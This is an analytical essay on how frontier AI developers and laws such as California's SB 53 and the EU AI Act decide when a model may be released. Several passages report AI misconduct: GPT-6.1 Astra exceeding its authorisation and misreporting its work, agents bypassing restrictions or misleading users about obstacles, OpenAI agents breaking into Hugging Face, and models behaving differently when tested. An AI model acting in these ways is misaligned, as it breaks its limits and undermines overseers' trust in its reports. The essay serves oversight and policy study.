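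In the same month, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they can see saved copies of models, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible. METR will study alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment evaluations. ITPro describes broad access and public reports but no power to stop a release, so the evaluators' role is advisory. They still give leadership and outsiders evidence that OpenAI's staff have not summarised first.

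### The stage reviews and the rewritten framework

In November 2026, OpenAI described reviews that must take place at each stage before a model moves on. These seem to be a result requirement that depends on the reviewers' judgement, because the company evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. On a narrower reading, they are a completion requirement, and a model can move on once the review has taken place.

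The role of the more senior bodies is less certain. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's safety committee. If Heron's developer used the same wording, Heron would need a safety review before it could start work inside the company, but the reviewers might never have to show that review to the advisory group.

For public releases, this "may" is hard to reconcile with the 2025 framework, which makes the group responsible for reviewing the reports on every covered deployment. Perhaps OpenAI uses the looser wording because the stage reviews also cover many smaller decisions that do not need senior attention. If the group's review is now optional for major releases, the review process is considerably weaker.

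A new edition of the framework could resolve this. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

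In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra has since reached Critical, and the framework is less developed than OpenAI had expected it to be by then. For a Critical model, the 2025 text calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It does not describe them, so outsiders cannot use it to check whether Astra's safeguards were adequate.

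OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. The document does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which the company called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework allows risk assessment to "take place throughout a model's lifecycle". For now, the April 2025 Preparedness Framework remains the fullest public account of who decides on a release at OpenAI.

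### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on reporting its work to users. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also reports that, according to Jain, a model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle, and that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

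This is good evidence that OpenAI's process can block a release, even of a commercially attractive model. OpenAI later cited the decision as an example of pacing its releases when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. But it is hard to tell how binding the process was. Jain gave no score or pass mark, and did not say whether OpenAI had set the pass mark before it saw the results, who made the decision, or what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended.

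It is also unclear which rules applied. The Preparedness Framework concerns severe harm, and a model that exceeds its instructions while tidying a spreadsheet causes far less harm than that. However, one way to show that a model with dangerous abilities is safe is to show that it consistently follows instructions. The framework lists attempts to escape a container and lying to please a user as evidence that a model does not. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults could therefore have counted against it under the framework, or OpenAI could have held it back as an unsatisfactory product without using the framework.

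The trade-off makes the missing pass mark more important. Suppose Heron's developer has two versions ready and tries each on 1,000 office tasks.

| Version of Heron | Tasks in which it exceeds its authority | Tasks it abandons |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 3 | 120 |
| Persistent | 9 | 40 |

If the developer allows at most five breaches of authority, it must reject the persistent version, however useful its persistence is. If managers instead weigh breaches against abandoned tasks, the decision depends on how much worse they consider a breach. If a breach is as bad as *w* abandoned tasks, the cautious version scores 3*w* + 120 and the persistent version 9*w* + 40, where lower is better. The persistent version scores better if *w* is below about 13, so managers would release it if they considered a breach ten times as bad as an abandoned task, but not if they considered it twenty times as bad.

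Jain refers to a "bar", which suggests a fixed limit, but a trade-off suggests weighing one fault against the other. Both could be true, for instance if OpenAI sets a minimum for staying within scope and then chooses the most persistent model that meets it. If OpenAI instead weighs the two faults, a new manager or a more urgent launch could change the decision even if the model stays the same.

The evaluations for the next generation of models cover similar faults. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December, the GPT-6.2 system cards describe tests of whether agents bypass explicit restrictions and whether models that couldn't finish a task mislead users about the obstacles they met. Publishing these tests makes it easier to track progress between models, but it doesn't establish what score would have been good enough for GPT-6.1 Astra.

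OpenAI's research also suggests that an absolute pass mark would be hard to interpret. OpenAI studied models that often think about what a test is trying to measure, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A limit of five breaches in 1,000 test tasks may therefore not mean five in 1,000 for customers. But models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a model that does much worse than its predecessor on the same tests deserves suspicion.

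### Anthropic's two decision-makers and its periodic reports

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the decision on a release is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. OpenAI's framework, by contrast, gives its safety specialists a formal role only as advisers. At both companies, the chief executive is still responsible for the launch date.

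If the case for going ahead relies on the risk that competitors already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust helps choose Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Neither the board nor the trust's members run the launch schedule.

This approval has more force than the board's general oversight at OpenAI because a release that needs it can't go ahead if nobody acts. Suppose Heron's board is busy with a takeover and never discusses the launch. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the chief executive's decision stands, because the board may intervene but doesn't have to. Under Anthropic's rule, the release has to wait for approval, but only if the company relies on the argument about competitors.

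Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so an ordinary release does not have to wait for a new one. If Heron's developer published a report in March and the next was due in September, it could release Heron in June without writing another. If reports were exactly six months apart and a model was released on a random day, the next full report would come three months later on average.

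Version 3.0 of the policy partly filled this gap. When Anthropic publicly released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to explain publicly, in the system card or elsewhere, how the new model affected the report's analysis. Someone still had to judge whether a model was "significantly" more capable, and a series of small improvements might each fall short of that standard even if they added up to a large one.

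For an ordinary release, the policy requires a decision by the responsible executives but no new Risk Report to support it. Anthropic still evaluates its models before release and publishes the results in system cards, and those evaluations may be just as thorough as before. But without the earlier implied promise to pause, a poor result is less binding, and much more depends on how the two executives respond to it.

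METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found one of its conclusions inadequately supported, though the conclusion may still have been correct. If a release had depended on Anthropic demonstrating that conclusion, METR's finding would have been a strong reason to delay until the company had better evidence. Because the report was not a condition of any particular release, Anthropic had a reason to improve its case but did not have to hold back a model.

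To give such a review more influence without letting the reviewers decide on the release, Heron's developer could require its two executives to answer each criticism in writing before the next launch. The executives might reply that the reviewers had missed an experiment, or that the disputed conclusion didn't affect the new model. If they had no good reply, they would at least find this out before the launch.

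### Google DeepMind, and how twelve frameworks scored

Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can go on general release only after the appropriate corporate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Like OpenAI's rule for High models, this is a result requirement that depends on judgement. The child-safety thresholds for Gemini 3.8 Flash are a firmer requirement. The framework's rule does not show whether the people on the governance body are also responsible for the launch date.

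A comparison of the written rules supports the impression that Google DeepMind's decision-making is the hardest of the three to follow. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Governance covers who makes decisions, who challenges and audits them, what the board oversees, and what the company tells outsiders.

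Each company received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion. A score of 10 per cent means the framework barely acknowledges the practice, and 50 per cent means it gives a structured approach with important gaps. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and another scored the remaining groups of criteria. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

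| | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy version 2.2) | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 20% |
| Median of the twelve companies | 20% | 18% |
| Best practices combined | 75% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues calculated the figures for combined practice by taking the highest score any company achieved on each criterion and averaging these scores by weight. Suppose one company scores 80 per cent for board oversight and zero for audit, and another scores the reverse. With equal weights, each company averages 40 per cent, but their combined best practices score 80 per cent. The 75 per cent for governance therefore means that companies have, between them, already written down good rules for most parts of the decision, although no single company has adopted them all.

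Governance had the largest gap between the median and the best combined practice, at 55 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while analyzing risks from frontier AI may need methods that researchers are still developing. A developer can name the person who decides on a release, and put an auditor outside that person's control, without waiting for those methods.

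Among the twelve companies scored, the median for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Only Anthropic documented a similar role in detail, for which it received 75 per cent. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. In most frameworks it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. No company promised not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators, which matters if those findings are meant to correct what leaders hear from their own staff.

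These scores measure what companies have written, so a firm may score badly despite careful private procedures, or score well while ignoring its published rules. They also measure whether a practice is present more than whether it works, so a company could get credit for appointing an auditor who knows little about AI. The researchers belong to SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, the developer that came second on governance with 38 per cent. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

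Anthropic's 49 per cent is also out of date, because the researchers scored the policy before version 3.0 changed its reports and its approach to pausing. The policy would still earn credit for its Responsible Scaling Officer under the same criteria, but the old total doesn't show how the current version would score. OpenAI's score better reflects its current public rules, at least until it publishes the rewritten framework.

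## When the law makes a company's evaluation steps binding

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The European Union also imposes some duties regardless of what a company has promised. Neither requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

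### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such models and had revenues, combined with those of its affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

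The count includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose Heron's developer used 8 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning. Neither figure reaches the limit alone, but they total 1.1 × 10^26, so Heron is a frontier model. If the developer earned $450 million last year, it must publish basic facts about Heron, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't need a framework. If it earns $600 million this year, it will need one from next January.

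A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten topics. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.

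SB 53 leaves the choice of tests and pass marks to the company, then makes them enforceable by requiring the company to comply with them. It creates a completion requirement or a result requirement only where the company has written one. If Heron's developer has promised to release the model only when testers break into at most two of fifty networks, releasing it after nine break-ins violates state law. If the developer has promised only to run the test, the same release is lawful, but skipping the test is still a violation.

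SB 53 covers a wider range of harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

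### The report at release, and the penalty

A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, summarises the catastrophic-risk assessments made under the framework, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps taken to fulfil the framework. The law requires only disclosure here, so an honest account of a bad result satisfies it. The developer can publish on launch day, so outsiders may have no time to object before the release.

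SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so internal use does not trigger this report. Instead, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The penalty depends on how severe the violation is and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law has no rule for counting violations, so a release that misses three required tests might count as one violation or three.

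The attorney general must first learn of a violation, and a system card may not reveal that a test was skipped. SB 53 therefore protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk if they report a violation to the attorney general, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, notes that older state law protects any California employee who reports a breach of SB 53.

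The fine is small compared with the cost of a delay. If a month's delay costs Heron's developer $40 million, or about $1.3 million a day, the maximum fine for one violation equals the cost of about 18 hours of delay. A manager who cared only about the fine would not postpone a launch to finish a week-long test. Managers may care more about being found to have broken the law, which could alarm customers and encourage other lawsuits.

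### The European route

The EU's AI Act directly requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A developer cannot avoid the evaluation by leaving it out of its own framework, as it might in California. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's limit.

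The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show that it complies with the Act in another way. The chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

Under the Code, a signatory defines in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept. It may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by those criteria. This is a result requirement, but the company sets the standard and judges whether the model meets it. OpenAI follows this approach in its Frontier Governance Framework. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, it will not deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk sufficiently.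 It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning out of date. The published framework gives no numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

The signatory must also give the European AI Office, which supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The Code lets the signatory submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. Even then, the signatory must have judged the risks acceptable before the launch.

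The Code is more specific than SB 53 about how to evaluate a model. According to Kodama and Chen, evaluators should have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, which may include a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends giving them at least twenty business days before release. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. These provisions would prevent Heron's developer from giving outsiders the finished model on Friday, launching on Monday and calling the weekend's work an external evaluation.

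The European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $2 billion, the maximum would be about $60 million, more than the cost of Heron's month of delay. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, a power that SB 53 does not give California.

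### New York, Illinois and the federal arrangements

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but with a more detailed framework and a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, where California generally allows 15 days. It therefore has the same main weakness as SB 53, because a release rule's force still depends largely on what the company has promised.

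Illinois SB 315 adds another required step, an audit, which can reveal whether the company completed the others. But the audit requirement does not set a result that the model must achieve. If the auditor reports that Heron's developer skipped the break-in test, Heron stays on sale unless another rule makes its release depend on the audit's findings.

| Law or arrangement | Must the developer carry out a step? | Must it reach a result? | What must it disclose? |
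|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if its own framework promises the step | Yes, if its own framework promises the result | Its framework, and a public report by release |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, including model evaluation | Under the Code, it must judge the risks acceptable by its own criteria | A report to the AI Office by market entry, with a limited delay |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | A more detailed framework and faster incident reports |
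| US federal arrangements of 2026 | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty |

California Governor Gavin Newsom pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework when he signed SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The federal arrangements made since then are voluntary. They include an executive order of 2 June 2026 and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that month in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A signatory that never hired the auditor would break its commitment, but that alone would not violate federal law.

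A voluntary accord does not pre-empt SB 53, because only federal law can do that. California might even enforce part of the accord. If Heron's developer signed it and then promised in its Californian framework to have an outside audit before each major release, the attorney general could seek a penalty for a skipped audit.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a safeguard rule

The first public dispute over SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that can work through long tasks with little help. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations. In one of these, it completed 80 per cent of a set of simulated network attack scenarios, compared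 with 53 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

These included measures against misuse, such as screening conversations and limiting access, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found them sufficient. The dispute was about a separate requirement in the Preparedness Framework for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developers' intentions. According to Fortune (2026), the requirement applies to large-scale internal deployment and is meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities.

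The Midas Project, a non-profit AI watchdog, claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI had already explained its reading of the framework in the system card. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests and that its internal experts agreed.

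OpenAI's reading has a sensible purpose. A model that can break into computers but loses track of its plan after an hour is much less likely to escape or sabotage research than one that can keep going for days. But a company's intentions are of little use to outsiders if its published words suggest something else. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

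For five months, OpenAI had monitored the internal use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, but not in real time. It acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. Both sides could largely agree on what OpenAI had done, so the main question is whether the framework required stronger safeguards.

| Reading of the framework | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need misalignment safeguards? |
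|---|---|
| High cyber ability is enough | Yes |
| High cyber ability is enough unless OpenAI can rule out long-range autonomy | Probably, because OpenAI had no robust test for it |
| OpenAI must find both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy | No, on OpenAI's assessment |

OpenAI used the third reading for autonomy, although it had treated the model's cyber ability as High because it couldn't rule that level out. It acknowledged that it lacked robust evaluations and thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a public test of command-line tasks.

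The system card reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation watched the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it also reports that the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack under realistic constraints. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

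The watchdog, The Midas Project, has the better argument if the framework's wording is as OpenAI describes it. If OpenAI's narrower reading of that wording is correct, the company has a respectable case, but it relies on tests that OpenAI admits are weak. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up the ambiguity before the release. That would have removed much of the legal dispute, but it would not have made the model safer.

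SB 53 excuses a false or misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception applies only to statements, so if a court decided that the framework required the safeguards, the exception would not cover OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading, though that belief might lead to a smaller penalty.

### What the attorney general has done

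In February the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating GPT-5.3-Codex. No court appears to have ruled on the allegation since. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safety experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune.

The state's later actions arose from that attack and similar incidents. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's Office announced a demand for information (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November. The first page of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public by claiming to test its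 models in secure environments with robust monitoring. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

The suit shows another way a voluntary promise can become legally enforceable. If Heron's developer advertises that it tests every model before release but doesn't, the state may be able to sue for deception, whether or not the promise appears in a framework. The remedies are also broader than SB 53's fine. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

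### Missing risk tiers in later releases

In September the Midas Project made a second set of allegations, this time about the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's framework under SB 53. The framework sorts risk into tiers from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied.

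This omission may matter little for cyberattacks. OpenAI's tiers 2 and 3 closely resemble its High and Critical levels, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical can work out its tier. The omission matters more for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess.

OpenAI writes in its newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made these estimates for Astra under the framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and its results by the time of release. If it didn't make them, it may have broken its own framework, though it could point out that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

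### Does the law reward vague promises?

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini of the companies covered by SB 53: "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Suppose two companies release models after the same nine break-ins. If the first had promised a limit of two and the second had promised to "conduct appropriate security testing and consider the results", only the first has broken its framework. A cautious lawyer would advise the first company to copy the second's wording.

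OpenAI's newer framework gives this objection some support. It states that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts and adopts "appropriate" safeguards, and it does not repeat the specific rule about misalignment safeguards that caused the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. This does not prove that OpenAI chose the wording to avoid liability. The company describes its methods in some fields, such as harmful manipulation, as still exploratory, and a precise threshold based on a poor test could be worse than an honest statement of uncertainty.

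The first reply to the objection is that the law sets a minimum. A Californian framework that omitted capability thresholds or the review before deployment would not comply, and the developer could be fined for publishing it. This prevents a company from avoiding the subject, but it does much less to stop one from covering all ten topics in general terms, because SB 53 requires a description of the company's approach and sets no standard of precision. New York's requirement for more detail should help, and so should the EU's duty to evaluate models, which applies however vaguely a company writes its own rules.

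Audits are only a partial answer. An auditor with access to Heron's test records could discover that nobody had run the break-in test, which an outsider reading the system card might never learn. But if the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, the auditor has little to check the company's tests against and may approve almost anything. To discourage vague promises, the auditor must also be able to report that a rule is too vague to audit.

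The size of the fine also affects how precisely a developer will word its promises. Suppose a precise promise gives Heron's developer a 10 per cent chance each year of an accidental breach, and the attorney general would pursue half of such breaches and win the maximum $1 million each time. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenues above $500 million. Vague wording would save that small sum, but the developer's staff would lose a clear rule. If California raised the maximum to $60 million without requiring more precise frameworks, the expected cost would rise to $3 million a year, and vague wording would become much more attractive.

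In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An amendment could make frameworks less vague by requiring them to name, for each capability threshold, the evaluation the developer will run, the deadline for running it, and what happens if the model fails or nobody runs the test. The developer would still choose the test and the pass mark, but the attorney general could check whether it had followed its framework.

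## Should required steps bind? The arguments

SB 53 can hold a company to its own written release rules, but it doesn't settle whether those rules should let a bad result block a launch. Supporters of binding rules mostly distrust decisions made in the week of a launch, while supporters of discretion mostly worry that the tests are unreliable. Which side is right depends a good deal on how much harm the model could do and how well the test detects the danger.

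### How a rule changes what people do before the test

Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave economists a reason to prefer rules even when the people in charge are wise and well informed. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. Once the houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People can predict this, so they build. If the government could commit to leaving the plain unprotected, sensible people would live elsewhere and the government would need no dams.

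Heron's developer could get into the same position. Suppose its engineers could repair the model's screening for $5 million if they started in the spring, but they have other work that their managers value more. In the autumn, Heron fails the break-in test. A month of repairs would now cost $40 million, while releasing the model unrepaired would cost the company an expected $30 million in damage claims. The chief executive correctly calculates that release is cheaper, and releases it. The engineers could foresee this in the spring, so they had little reason to start early. If everyone had known that Heron could not be released if it failed, the engineers would have made the repairs in the spring, and the company would have saved $25 million.

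Kydland and Prescott express this with a two-period model. The overall value *S* depends on what people do in each period, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and on the policies π₁ and π₂. People choose *x*₁ with an eye to the policy they expect later. A policymaker who waits until the second period treats *x*₁ as settled, and so leaves this term out of the calculation:

(∂*X*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁)]

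The part before the multiplication sign is the effect of the later policy on people's earlier choices. The part in square brackets is the value of a change in those choices, including its effect on what people do afterwards. If either is zero, the policymaker loses nothing by waiting to decide. So if Heron's engineers would have repaired the screening anyway, the chief executive loses nothing by leaving her decision open.

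Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and the committee that awarded the two men their 2004 Nobel Prize called it the key insight of the paper. AI development shows some sign of it too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, says earlier versions acted as a "forcing function" that got staff to do safety work they would otherwise have struggled to prioritise. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the flood-plain argument if staff believed that unfinished safeguards could stop a launch.

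### Launch pressure and outside checks

A more familiar argument is that people judge badly under pressure. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. Likewise, managers should perhaps set Heron's pass mark in the spring, because in launch week they will find reasons to excuse nine break-ins.

Evidence that launches distort judgement has to come from launches, not from Kydland and Prescott's model. The policymaker in that model weighs the future properly throughout, and Kydland and Prescott write that the bad outcomes are "not due to myopia". OpenAI made the kind of mistake the argument predicts when it trusted favourable user ratings over its testers' unease about GPT-4o, but one case cannot show how common such mistakes are.

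If launch pressure distorts decisions, it probably distorts them most for the models that most need testing. A version of Heron that can break into well-defended networks will take longer to test than one that only tidies code, and it may have more customers waiting. A developer that skips the test whenever the schedule is tight would then tend to skip it for its most dangerous models. It could complete the test for 90% of its releases and still miss most of those where the result mattered.

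Binding rules are also easier for outsiders to check. An auditor can count the break-ins and compare the total with a limit of two. To check whether a chief executive gave nine break-ins "due consideration", the auditor would have to work out what she knew and thought. Anthropic's policy reflects this difference. The company commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, and limits that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

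Checking also matters for the flood-plain argument, because a rule can change the engineers' plans only if they believe management will keep it. If the chief executive can quietly ignore the pass mark, the engineers will expect her to, and they will neglect screening just as they would without a rule.

### What overrides cost

Suppose developers plan 1,000 releases, of which 100 are dangerous. A test flags 80 of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 135 of the 900 safe ones. If the test is binding and every flag blocks a release, developers release 20 dangerous models and delay 135 safe ones. If managers have discretion and override half of all flags at random, developers release 60 dangerous models and delay about 68 safe ones.

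The table shows the average cost per planned release if each delay of a safe model costs $40 million, for three fixed amounts of harm per dangerous release. The managers in the bottom two rows also override about half of all flags, but their choices are better or worse than chance.

| What managers do with a flag | Dangerous models released (share of all planned releases) | Safe models held back (share of all planned releases) | Average cost if harm is $40 million | Average cost if harm is $200 million | Average cost if harm is $2 billion |
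|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it, or never run the test | 10% | 0% | $4.0m | $20.0m | $200.0m |
| Always obey it | 2% | 13.5% | $6.2m | $9.4m | $45.4m |
| Override half of all flags at random | 6% | 6.75% | $5.1m | $14.7m | $122.7m |
| Override 10% of true alarms and 75% of false ones | 2.8% | 3.4% | $2.5m | $7.0m | $57.4m |
| Override 70% of true alarms and 38% of false ones | 7.6% | 8.4% | $6.4m | $18.5m | $155.3m |

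Overriding flags at random never costs less than both obeying every flag and ignoring every flag, because its average cost is exactly halfway between theirs. If *H* is the harm from a dangerous release and *D* is the cost of delaying a safe one, obeying costs 0.02*H* + 0.135*D* on average and ignoring costs 0.10*H*. Obeying is cheaper once *H* is more than about 1.7 times *D*, or $67.5 million here. This assumes that delaying a dangerous model costs nothing, because it needed repairs anyway. If that delay also costs $40 million, the threshold rises to $107.5 million.

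In the table, skilled managers, who can tell false alarms from true ones, do better than a binding rule when the harm from a dangerous release is $40 million or $200 million, because they spare about a hundred safe models a delay and release only eight additional dangerous ones. Their advantage disappears once the harm exceeds about $506 million. At $2 billion, each of those eight releases costs as much as fifty needless delays.

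For overrides to be worthwhile at that level of harm, managers would have to be about thirty times as likely to override a false alarm as a true one. If they override 75 per cent of false alarms, they can override only 2.5 per cent of true ones, or two of the eighty. Managers might be able to tell the two apart that well, but a developer would need a record of hundreds of true alarms to show it, and no developer has made nearly enough releases for that.

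The bottom row shows what launch pressure might do. If the most dangerous models are also the most valuable, managers may override true alarms more often than false ones. The developer would then release more dangerous models and delay more safe ones than if it tossed a coin to decide whether to override each alarm.

### Noisy tests and tests that go out of date

These results assume that one planned release in ten is dangerous, but nobody knows whether that is true of real models. If the figure is one in a hundred, the same test flags 8 dangerous models and about 149 safe ones, so roughly 95 per cent of its flags are false alarms. A binding rule then pays for itself only if a dangerous release does more than about $740 million of harm. A company that holds back about nineteen safe models for every dangerous one it catches will struggle to keep its staff's support for the test.

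But noise is a weak objection where the harm is severe. OpenAI's framework concerns economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. At $100 billion per dangerous release, obeying the test would be worthwhile even if only one release in 13,000 were dangerous. The $40 million leaves out what the public loses while it waits for a useful model. For something like a cyber defence tool, that loss could be several times as large. But if one release in ten is dangerous, it would have to be nearly 1,500 times as large to reverse the conclusion for a test this accurate.

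A harder problem is that tests become outdated. According to its changelog, Anthropic made its policy less prescriptive in October 2024, replacing evaluations specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. It made this change because fixed tests might miss new risks or signal danger too early. Its most accurate tests were also changing so often that having the board approve them in advance was impractical.

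The same revision removed a fixed safety margin between current models and the next threshold, and a rule that testers should spend 1 per cent of a model's computing budget on drawing out its abilities. It also allowed up to six months of improvements between full assessments, instead of three, because the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests when they could have been building better ones. Requiring developers to complete set steps can therefore make testing worse if the steps demand too much of the wrong kind of testing.

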